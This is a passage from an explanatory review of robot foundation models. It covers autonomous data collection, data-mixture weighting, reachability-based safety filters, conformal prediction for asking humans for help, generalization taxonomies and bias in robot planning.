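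They wanted to use a household task like folding laundry, but laundry was too varied, so they tried folding a sock. After 250 demonstrations the policy succeeded only about 30% of the time, and a program for recognizing a properly folded sock was wrong in 10–20% of cases, even after training on 900 examples. They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success was easy to detect. But the same policy got worse over several hundred attempts in a day and recovered after the mitt was left unused for some hours, apparently because handling had bent it out of shape. About once in 100 attempts the mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach, until they tied a string to it so the robot could pull it back.

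They ended up with five simulated tasks and two real ones with rigid objects, in which the robot hung a roll of tape on a hook and placed a plastic nut on a peg. The study took more than 100 hours of autonomous collection and over 10,000 real-world trials. The robot's own data typically improved success by about 10%, but the gains often leveled off, and the data occasionally hurt performance. A few more human demonstrations usually helped more than autonomous data, even ten times as much of it. The most useful demonstrations started from positions where the robot had failed, so its practice helped show people what to demonstrate.

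Mirchandani and colleagues concluded that demonstrations were a better use of human effort. Their comparison of data is solid, but their curve of total effort is a conceptual sketch, not a measurement in hours. They also acknowledged two limits that now look important. Most of their policies learned a single task, and all were trained from scratch, without the pretraining the 2021 argument relied on.

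*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), again with Sadigh as last author, reports more success with a robot in Stanford's East Asia Library. The robot spent two weeks photographing 2,103 shelves while a vision-language model read the spines. A program compared each reading with the library's catalog and kept those that matched well enough. Training the model on these readings raised its accuracy at identifying books from 32.0% to 71.8%. It also improved the model's reading of difficult English and Chinese text elsewhere. The robot saved librarians an estimated 18.7 hours of work.

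The library avoided the worst problems of the sock and the mitt. Taking a photograph doesn't disturb the shelf, so nobody has to reset it, and the robot's readings can be checked against the catalog with almost no extra work. The robot got better at reading, but its movements followed a fixed program throughout. The result supports the claim that robots can gather useful data at scale, but it is little evidence on whether they can teach themselves to handle objects.

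Reinforcement learning is more relevant to that. Sadigh, Mirchandani, Finn and Perry Dong wrote *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, which Stanford ILIAD lists under a 2026 conference. In batch online reinforcement learning, a robot makes many attempts with a fixed policy, and the policy learns from all of them afterward.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), who did not include Sadigh, ran ten rounds of this kind on up to 144 tasks at once. They started from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that could pick up the simulated objects about 30% of the time. They made 20 attempts per task in each round, for a total of 28,800 in the largest run.

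They compared three ways to learn from the attempts. The simplest was to imitate the successes, essentially the method that Mirchandani and colleagues had mostly tested. The other two trained a *critic*, a model that estimates how much reward will follow from a given movement. One used the critic to choose the best of 32 movements that the unchanged policy proposed, and the other trained the policy to produce movements that the critic rated highly. Unlike imitation of successes, a critic can also learn from failures, such as a dropped mug.

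When the policies trained on several tasks, using the critic to change the policy beat imitation by 43 to 50 percentage points. On tasks outside the training set, the critics raised success by up to 58 points in unfamiliar rooms and 39 points with unfamiliar objects. Practice on only one task lowered success with unfamiliar objects, because the policy forgot some of what it could do before. This suggests that narrow practice and the choice of learning method partly caused the poor results of 2024.

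But all of this happened in simulation, where resetting a scene and checking for success, the main obstacles in the real laboratory, took almost no effort. Progress was also uneven. The method with the highest overall scores made the policy worse at picking up wine bottles. On a second set of simulated tasks, which differed more from one another, practice did not improve performance on unfamiliar ones.

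Ai and colleagues offer some evidence from real robots. They trained π0.7 partly on attempts by earlier models, including models that had improved through reinforcement learning. Without this data, π0.7 did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, with the largest drop in jobs finished per hour. But people had to grade the attempts and mark the mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, still lists resets, success detection and keeping conditions stable among the major burdens of collecting data autonomously. Robots can now learn a good deal from their own experience, as the 2021 report expected, but much of the human work has moved from steering robots to supervising their practice.

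### Choosing what to train on

More data is not always better, and Sadigh said in 2023 that researchers should curate it. At the time, they mostly chose data by intuition. The RT-X developers used 12 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment and decided themselves how heavily to weight each one. Most of OpenVLA's dataset weights came from an earlier model, whose developers had favored datasets that seemed varied.

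Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, with Sadigh as last author, found a way to calculate the weights. They first train a reference policy on all the datasets in proportion to their size. They then train a second policy and compare the two on each dataset. The measure is the *loss*, which is higher when a policy predicts the recorded movements less well. The difference between the second policy's loss and the reference's is the *excess loss*, and a dataset gets more weight while its excess loss is high. In symbols, the method looks for

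min over π, max over α, of Σ αᵢ [L(π, Dᵢ) − L(π_ref, Dᵢ)],

where Dᵢ is a dataset, αᵢ its weight, L the loss, π the second policy and π_ref the reference. The weights add up to 1. These invented numbers show why the subtraction matters.

| Dataset | Second policy's loss | Reference's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up blocks | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Unscrewing bottle caps, with erratic movements | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
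| Opening drawers | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The excess loss favors the drawers, where the reference policy's lower loss shows that the second policy can still improve. Using the second policy's loss alone would favor the bottle caps, which neither policy can predict well. Once the weights are settled, the researchers discard both policies and train a new one on the weighted mixture.

Robot datasets use different units and speeds, which can distort the comparison. Hejna and colleagues showed this by mixing real recordings with others whose movements they had replaced with random noise. The noise got 94% of the weight when the two sets of movements were on different scales, and 16% after they rescaled each dataset separately. They also stopped training early, because a policy that has memorized a small dataset has almost no loss left to compare.

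On real robots, policies trained with the calculated weights did 38% better on average than those trained with uniform weights, and 32% better than those trained with the weights experts had chosen for the RT-X models. Training on a quarter of the data, selected using the calculated weights, worked nearly as well as training on all of it. *ProMix* (2026), a later method, matched Re-Mix's success rate within the margin of error and clearly beat uniform weights, so the benefit of choosing a good mixture does not seem limited to one method. ProMix needs less computing than Re-Mix, whose full search takes twice as much as training the final policy.

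Ai and colleagues object that filtering is laborious and wastes information. They prefer to keep poor recordings and label every recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they prompt it for a quick attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. This in effect adds another condition to the policy, p(actions | observations, goal, quality). In the mug example, it would let a model learn from the fast reaches without copying them.

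They tested this on laundry by training on the best 30% of the recordings, then the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. With labels, the model kept improving as they added worse data, but without them it could get worse. Removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks made the model much worse at unfamiliar jobs, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. Labels may therefore reduce the need to throw bad recordings away, but the data still has to include enough varied tasks.

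## Safety and reliability in unfamiliar settings

Even a policy trained on very varied recordings will eventually have to work in a kitchen unlike any of those recorded. The fourth premise of the 2021 argument is that engineers can make a robot safe there, including while it is still learning. Bommasani and colleagues expected the risks to differ from those of language models because a robot acts directly on the physical world. People can often catch a language model's mistake before they act on it, but a robot may break a plate before anyone notices its mistake.

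The robotics section described a chicken-and-egg problem. Engineers have to set safety limits before the robot collects data, but some dangers appear only during collection. Suppose they send a robot into a new kitchen with a limit on its grip and a ban on touching the stove. It leaves a glass half over the edge of the counter, which neither rule forbids, and the glass falls before the engineers can add a rule about edges. Stricter rules can also limit what the robot learns, since a robot that must stay away from the stove cannot learn to fry an egg. Bommasani and colleagues warned that safety guarantees might make a robot worse at its task or cause it to fail in new ways.

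The simplest remedy in "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" was to change the kitchen or the robot so that nothing irreversible can happen. Engineers could remove everything breakable or replace whatever the robot breaks, and the robot could put things back after each attempt. This is practical in a laboratory, but a kitchen with nothing breakable in it is not much like a home kitchen. For policies that behave unexpectedly, the paper suggested realistic simulators, formal tools for evaluating safety, and causal analysis to find out what produces a robot's behavior. It also suggested mathematical guarantees, such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and safety boundaries that a human operator can understand.

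### When it is too late to brake

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way to calculate the states from which a robot can still avoid harm. An engineer first marks the states that count as failure, such as the gripper hitting a glass. The calculation then works backward to find every state from which failure is unavoidable, whatever the robot does next. The states left over are the safe set. In symbols, each state s gets a value

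V(s) = max over π, min over t, of ℓ(sₜ),

where π is a policy, t is time and ℓ is the distance from failure. V is the closest the robot comes to failure if it does its best to stay away, and the state is safe if V is above zero.

Suppose a gripper is moving straight toward a glass and can slow down by at most 2 meters per second every second. It needs v²/4 meters to stop from a speed of v meters per second, which is 25 centimeters at 1 meter per second. If the gripper is 30 centimeters away at that speed, it can stop with 5 centimeters to spare, so V is 5 centimeters. At 20 centimeters, it can no longer stop in time. A *safety filter* based on this calculation leaves the policy's actions unchanged inside the safe set and takes over at the edge, in this case by braking.

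Two numbers describe the state in this example. An arm with seven joints needs 14, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting the objects around it. On a grid with 100 values for each number, the example has 10,000 states to check and the arm has 10²⁸. A robot that sees the kitchen through cameras also cannot determine its state exactly.

Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, looked for guarantees that would suit robots built on foundation models. They found well-established methods for systems that follow linear equations and a recent result for small problems with a fixed list of states, but neither fits these robots. When and how such guarantees are possible for them "remains largely unanswered".

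More recent work mostly puts a filter around the policy without proving anything about the policy itself. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a filter to an unmodified vision-language-action model. The filter represents the gripper and each object as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and makes the smallest change to the model's proposed movement that keeps the gripper's ellipsoid clear of the obstacles. If no movement would keep it clear, the robot makes an emergency stop. This addresses only gripper collisions. The filter doesn't cover the robot's elbow, and it would not stop the robot from pouring hot oil onto the floor.

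*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) is closer to the approach envisioned in the 2021 section. It describes a neural network that learns the reachability calculation for limits stated in words, using a vision-language-action model's internal representation of the scene. Operators can also understand limits stated in words. But a neural network only approximates the safe set, so the filter loses the certainty that made reachability attractive. One of the paper's questions is whether such filters work when the robot makes no errors about its surroundings, but a robot in a real kitchen will make some. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a related method, which chooses movements that keep a safe future possible.

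Stopping a robot is not always safe. Kojima and colleagues point out that an emergency stop generally solves the problem in a factory, where people can keep their distance. In a home, a robot that freezes while holding a heavy pan over a child is still dangerous.

### Which bowl?

A robot can avoid some accidents by asking a question first. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan their next step. Sadigh was twelfth of the 14 authors, who worked at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

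The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The program then prompts the model to pick the right option and records the probability it gives to each letter from A to E. Letters are used because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

The model may be very confident in a wrong answer, so these probabilities are not reliable by themselves. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to decide how many options to keep. People first label the right option in N example situations. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit. If the user will tolerate an error rate of ε, the cutoff q̂ is the score in position

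⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

when the scores run from lowest to highest. The brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the program keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose there are nine examples and ε is 20%. The model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8 is 0.70, so the program keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

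To see why this works, imagine scoring the new situation too. If it comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the right option is in the set. In general,

P(correct plan in set) ≥ 1 − ε.

This holds even if the model's confidence is nearly worthless, but the sets get bigger and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E, the planner still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time.

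The formula's guarantee is an average over the sets of examples that people might have collected, so an unlucky set could do worse. The researchers therefore used 400 examples and adjusted the cutoff so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the set they had. For jobs with several steps, they scored each sequence by the step with the lowest confidence, so that ε applied to the whole job.

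The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been given, and a mobile robot put away or threw out items in an office kitchen. The baseline in the table adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a set threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold in simulation so that the baseline would plan as well as KnowNo.

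| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Baseline | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Baseline | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking was clearly helpful, and KnowNo asked less often than the baseline. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting jobs, but the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous.

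In the kitchen tests, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time, which met the target, but it completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution, so the robot can still drop the bowl. The guarantee also depends on the text given to the language model describing the objects correctly and on the person answering accurately. It treats all errors alike, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting an apple in the wrong bin. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up by other researchers, adds a check on whether a step is feasible.

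The most important assumption for the 2021 argument is that new situations resemble the calibration examples. This may well not hold when a robot moves to an unfamiliar kitchen. Ren and colleagues suggest that the robot could collect new examples with its user at home. Needing new examples is a milder form of the chicken-and-egg problem, because people can label plans before the robot carries any of them out.

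KnowNo does not apply directly to models such as OpenVLA, which output movements rather than choosing from a list of plans. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) worked on models that turn random noise into a movement over several small steps. They trained two copies of a model on the same data in different orders and measured how much the copies disagreed at each step. Strong disagreement suggests that the model has not seen enough similar situations. They used conformal prediction, with data from successful runs only, to set the level of disagreement that triggers an alarm.

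The alarm's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it let pass, was 72%, against 64% for the next best method. Guessing would score 50%. The alarm let 81% of successes pass, so it probably caught somewhat under two-thirds of the failures. Four copies scored 78% in the real-robot tests, against 73% for two, but made the model take about two and a half times as long to produce a movement. An alarm like this is useful for deciding when to call a person or which demonstrations to collect next, but it misses too many failures to be a robot's main protection.

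### A carrot, a plate and 55 changes

A setting can be unfamiliar in many ways, and a robot that can handle a new tablecloth may still fail at a higher table. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies these differences. Sadigh was the last author, and a robotics journal published the paper in January 2026. The researchers start from a task the robot has learned and change one thing. The change is visual if the robot's first camera image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioral if the robot has to move differently. A change can be of one kind or several, which gives seven categories, and the researchers divided these into 22 finer types.

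| Kind of change | Example, starting from "put carrot on plate" |
|---|---|
| Visual | The sink is a different color |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioral | The carrot is heavier but looks the same |
| Visual and behavioral | The carrot starts in a different position |
| Semantic and behavioral | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | The plate is a new color, and the instruction names it |
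| All three | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

Researchers tested OpenVLA, its smaller relative MiniVLA, and another group's reimplementation of π0, an early Physical Intelligence model. Each model had five trials on each of four toy-sink tasks and 55 variations of them, for a total of 885 trials. All three models struggled with most types of change. They were mostly weak on semantic changes, which is surprising because each was built on a language model trained on a great deal of text. OpenVLA was the best at interpreting descriptions of objects but noticeably worse than the others on visual changes.

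Training OpenVLA on a much larger mix of robot data raised its average success on changes that were both visual and behavioral from 22% to 48%, an improvement from more data as predicted in the 2021 section. The extra data did not significantly help with the types of change the model had handled worst, such as a new camera angle or a differently shaped object. A language model 14 times larger raised success on semantic changes from 18% to 35%, but this difference could be due to chance.

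Success on one kind of change also poorly predicted success on another. Across models, the average correlation between types of change in different categories was only 0.02. Even within the semantic category it was −0.07, so a model that follows a reworded instruction may still fail to identify the orange object. These figures come from very few models, but if they hold up, engineers cannot infer from tests under new lighting that a robot will be safe with new objects.

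In a second study, on two-armed robots with thousands of hours of training data, Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device did consistently better than two other models. For example, it could follow instructions in a new language, while the others failed almost entirely. Three of the study's six authors worked at Google DeepMind.

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses when they tested five models on 120 tabletop tasks in a realistic simulator, one of the remedies on the 2021 list. The models had learned only from real robots, so they could not have memorized the simulator. The best model, π0.5, succeeded 28% of the time, and vaguer instructions cut that to 15.3%. On two easy tasks, it succeeded in at least 90% of trials under every change of lighting, but in only 60% when the researchers moved the robot's wrist camera.

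The simulator ranked four of the models in the same order as an independent set of real-world tests. This is encouraging, but four is a small sample and the tasks included no cloth or cables. Neither study included π0.7, the newer model that folded shirts with unfamiliar arms, so current models may well do better. Changing one condition at a time is a simple kind of causal analysis, but it does not show why the model depends so much on its wrist camera. Kojima and colleagues recommend causal methods for unfamiliar conditions, but the work they cite on these methods is about machine learning in general and does not test large robot models.

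Most of these numbers measure success rather than safety. Gao and colleagues ended a trial if the robot got into a dangerous or irrecoverable state, but their main results do not separate those trials from harmless failures. A robot can also succeed after making a mistake. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that picked up the wrong object before completing its task, and their software records such mistakes, along with drops and collisions.

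Accidents are also hard to measure because they may be rare. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. A robot that breaks something in 18% of attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 15 without an accident. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 trials on a real robot, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They found that choosing each test based on what earlier tests had left uncertain typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. Comparing results between laboratories is harder still because their robots, rooms and procedures differ, as *X2Real* (2026) points out.

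None of these tests includes anyone trying to make the robot misbehave. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) review 96 papers on security and privacy and conclude that deliberate attacks can also cause physical harm.

### Bias in what robots do

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) warned in its introduction that any model adapted from a foundation model may inherit that model's biases, but the robotics section did not discuss bias. Sadigh raised the question for robots in her 2023 slides. There is now some evidence on this, mostly about the language and vision models that plan for robots.

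*Encoding Inequity* (2025) compares descriptions of robot caregiving that language models wrote for people of different ages, races, genders and other groups. The descriptions differed in features such as length, complexity and emotional tone. This suggests that a care robot using such a model might treat people differently, though differences in the descriptions don't show that it would. Some differences may be appropriate, since an 80-year-old may need more help than a 30-year-old.

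*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) deals more directly with robot behavior. In one example, a vision-language model had to choose a robot's path through a mapped building, and the request included personal details such as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian". The researchers report that such details can lead the model to plan unfairly, and they give a second example about delivering packages. Leaving out details that the robot does not need is one precaution, but it will not always work because a robot with a camera can see whom it is serving.

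Neither study tested whether a policy that outputs movements treats people differently. Guarantees like KnowNo's would not rule out such differences, because they apply to the average over all situations. Suppose three-quarters of the calibration examples come from people who ask for eggs and toast, and a quarter from people who ask for idlis. A robot that plans correctly for 95% of the first group and 55% of the second would still meet an overall target of 85%.
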